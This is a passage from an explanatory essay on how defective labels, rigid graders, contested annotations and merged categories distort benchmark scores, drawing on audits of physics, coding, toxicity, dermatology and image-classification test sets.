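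For four of the six, the physicists reviewed all 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. In 143 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95, the grading program had rejected a correct answer. The model had answered the remaining 12 incorrectly.

The rejected answers show a problem that has nothing to do with the truth of the label. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, where $P$ is the weight of each ball. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are the same quantity, but the grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. An accuracy score depends on the rule for what counts as a match as well as on the labels. (Chandra and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by asking for numbers instead of formulas.)

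Other questions had no single answer. One asked for the lowest energy of a model of a magnet but did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues excluded or repaired the defective questions and regraded all six benchmarks with one method. The table gives the average percentage of attempts marked correct before and after these changes.

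| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
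| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

Repairing the questions accounts for less than half of the rise on CritPt. The official answers are secret, so the physicists worked out their own for the 56 questions they had the expertise to check. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% against those answers on the original wording.

Reviewing only one model's failures can also favour that model. Suppose two equally good models take a test with 80 clear questions and 20 ambiguous ones. Both get 72 of the clear questions right. On each ambiguous question, the answer key follows one of two sound readings, and each model happens to choose that reading half the time, so both score 82%. Auditors then review the questions the first model failed and remove the ten ambiguous ones. The first model matched the key on all ten ambiguous questions that remain, but the second matched it on only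 about five. The first model now scores 82 out of 90, or 91%, and the second about 77 out of 90, or 86%.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol overtook Gemini for first place on PHYBench and UGPhysics, two of the four benchmarks where the physicists reviewed only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. The bias from this selective review may have contributed, though so did the new grading, and the lead on each benchmark was no more than about one question. Ansari and colleagues point out that they removed questions for being defective, not for being hard, and that the model had often solved them correctly despite a wrong reference answer. That is a good defence of the general finding that the old scores were much too low, but it doesn't remove GPT-5.6-Sol's advantage over the other two models.

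### Tests that pass bad work

Faulty labels can also raise a score. In the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, a model has to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic screen flagged 286 tasks and five software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and a separate review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

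Some of the tests checked for details that weren't in the instructions, so working software failed. Others barely tested the requested feature, so unfinished work passed. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Nobody can tell from the score how many of those passes were good solutions, unfinished work, or lucky guesses about a hidden requirement.

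### Ceilings on contested items

So far every item has had a correct answer. Suppose instead that everybody agrees about half the comments in a test set, while the other half divide people 60 to 40. A program has to give one answer per comment. Its best choice is always the more popular one, which matches

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

or 80% of individual labels. No program can do better, however clever it is. Against majority labels, the same program can score 100%. The 100% means that it always gives the most popular answer, and the 80% is the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with it.

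Even the 100% score requires a large panel. If only five people label each comment, their majority will match the wider population's majority on 68% of the contested comments. A program that always gives the population's majority answer will therefore score about 84%. To score much higher, it would have to predict which five people labelled each comment. The repeated votes on nine test sets showed that a different five can easily reverse the result.

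Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, calculated what happens to real scores when every annotator counts. Their method first tries to remove careless labels. It estimates how often people depart from the answer they would usually give, ideally from questions that the same annotator answered more than once. If annotators slip 10% of the time and 60% of the labels on a comment say "toxic", the share $s$ who would usually say so satisfies

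$$0.6 = 0.9s + 0.1(1-s)$$

so $s$ is 62.5%. In this example, removing the slips raises the best possible agreement on the comment from 60% to only 62.5%. The method then compares the program's answer with the usual answer of each annotator.

Programs for one well-known toxicity task had reported AUCs of up to 0.95. Gordon and colleagues scored an imaginary "oracle" that reproduces every merged label and would therefore have an AUC of 1 by the ordinary method. When they counted each annotator separately, the oracle's AUC was 0.73. The change in method made little difference for object recognition, where people mostly agree.

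Gordon told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that near-perfect scores had led some people to think they could use such models as "a sort of black box to test for toxicity". They have good reason to be cautious, because the figure of 0.73 shows how many people would object to the decisions of even a flawless model.

But the usual answer can still be wrong. A program that recognised "magpie" as a slur would agree with only three of the ten annotators, so it would score lower than a program that took the word to mean only the bird. Counting everyone's stable opinion measures how many people would accept a decision, but that number might be different if they knew what the townspeople know.

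### Melanoma in second place

Contested labels can hide dangerous mistakes in medicine. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied programs that classify photographs of skin into 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, then takes the condition with the most points as the ground truth.

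In one case, six dermatologists looked at a lesion. Haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, ranked first among their diagnoses, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, ranked second. Two programs could each list three conditions. Program A listed haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while program B included both haemangioma and melanoma. Both programs are correct by the usual method, although program A left out a cancer that five of the six dermatologists had mentioned.

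Stutz and colleagues replaced the single winner with 1,000 plausible versions of the ground truth. Conditions with more support from the doctors ranked first in more of these versions. Program B's list contained the top condition in nearly all versions. Program A's list contained it in 70% of them under one statistical model and 52% under another.

At least a quarter of the test cases had a seriously uncertain label. The share of cases in which a program's three guesses included the top condition varied by up to four percentage points, depending on which version of the ground truth Stutz and colleagues used. When they required a program to name the same two or three leading conditions as the ground truth, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four programs changed.

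The method requires a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues show results for a range of values. The method also assumes that the dermatologists judge independently, so if a bad photograph misled all six in the same way, the method would still assign a label with high confidence.

### Accuracy rises when categories merge

Doctors are more certain when they only have to sort conditions into low, medium and high risk, although Stutz and colleagues found that many cases were still uncertain. Using fewer categories generally makes a test easier. The Mars terrain program described by Högberg and colleagues was 74% accurate with 14 categories, and its successor was 92% accurate with five.

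The accuracy scores do not show that the new program is better at identifying Martian terrain, because they also depend on how the classes are defined. Confusing two kinds of sand is an error if they are separate classes but not if both are labeled "sand", and if the only class were "Mars", every program would be 100% accurate.

The researchers trained a new program on the broader classes, so the 18-point rise may come from both easier scoring and better learning. Regrouping the old program's answers into the five classes and scoring them again would separate the two effects. If the old program then scored 90%, only two of the 18 points would come from the retraining. A team that has to land a rover also needs to know how often the program mistakes ground that would trap the wheels for ground that wouldn't, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

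### What better scoring costs

Correcting a test set takes experts a lot of time. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent an average of 67 seconds on an image, compared with five seconds for the online workers. At that rate, one expert would need about 930 hours to review all 50,000 test images once. Ansari and colleagues couldn't check 14 of the 70 CritPt questions because they didn't have enough suitable experts. Reviewing only suspicious items takes less time, but a team should also review a random sample of the items the model passed, because wrong labels that raise a score will otherwise go unnoticed.

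Removing defective questions also changes what a test measures. HLE-Physics lost 86 of its 202 questions this way. The new score measures how well a model answers clear questions, but a physicist using the model at work will sometimes ask unclear ones.

Even a well-corrected test set doesn't last. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, was a repaired version of an earlier coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that the company stopped using it because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models could have been trained on its tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that recommendation after the audit.

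For contested items, a client can score a program's stated probabilities against the label distribution, but this requires many labels per item. If a comment divides the public 60 to 40, five annotators will reproduce that exact split only 35% of the time. One set of labels for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 used about 50 annotators per image. Gordon and colleagues object that a program could match every distribution perfectly and still make decisions that many people reject. That's true, but a site needs both good estimates and good decisions, so it makes sense to score them separately.

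Plank complained in 2022 that few studies considered data, modelling and evaluation together. This matters when a client keeps every label for training but tests against majority labels. A program that has learned to rate the magpie comment "30% toxic" then gets no credit for the 30%.

Reporting results by annotator group shows who disagrees with the program. If townspeople supply three labels in ten, a toxicity filter that agrees with 80% of all labels might agree with 95% of outsiders' labels and 45% of townspeople's. The client has to recruit enough townspeople to make the 45% figure reliable. With 200 of their labels, each on a different comment, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

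A client can also score one program against several ground truths. A car-damage program might be 90% accurate by the insurer's definition of "severe" and 70% accurate by the breakdown service's. Each buyer would learn how well the program fits its own definition, but the seller would be tempted to advertise only the 90%. Choosing the definitions before anyone has seen the results, and publishing every score, would prevent this.

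### When rankings survive

Many researchers use benchmarks mainly to find out which program is better. Label errors that are independent of the programs' mistakes lower every program's score, but the better program still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The formula for measured accuracy multiplies the gap between two programs by $1-2e$. With 10% of labels wrong, programs that are right 95% and 94% of the time score 86.0% and 85.2%. The smaller gap takes more test items to detect.

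The evidence partly supports this reply. The 34 ImageNet programs kept roughly the same order after Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels. The three language models kept theirs on four of the six physics benchmarks, even though their scores changed greatly.

The ranking of programs is much less reliable when one repeats more of the annotators' mistakes than another. A five-point lead in true accuracy disappears from the measured scores if the weaker program repeats wrong labels on an extra 2.5% of the items. This is most likely when only one program has learned from the annotators who labelled the test set.

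Doubtful labels also make small leads in accuracy unreliable. Stutz and colleagues found that 178 of the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's test set, or 1.8%, had labels that were less than 99% certain (the paper says 0.2%, apparently by mistake). They note that new programs often beat the previous best on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.2 percentage points, or 20 photographs.

A correct ranking may not be what the client needs. A hospital deciding whether to use any program at all has to know how often the best one is wrong. On HLE-Physics, the three models finished in the same order before and after the audit, but a reader of the old scores would have concluded that the best of them failed more than half the questions.

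If the client only needs to know which of two programs is more accurate, experts can check just the items on which the programs disagree. Suppose two programs give different answers on 140 of 2,000 yes-or-no items. On the other 1,860, both are right or both are wrong, so label errors there can't change which program is ahead. The client can have experts check the 140 without telling them which program gave which answer, and count an item as a tie if careful experts still disagree about it. Unlike an audit of one model's failures, this treats both programs alike. It would not show how accurate either program is, because nobody would have checked the other 1,860 labels.
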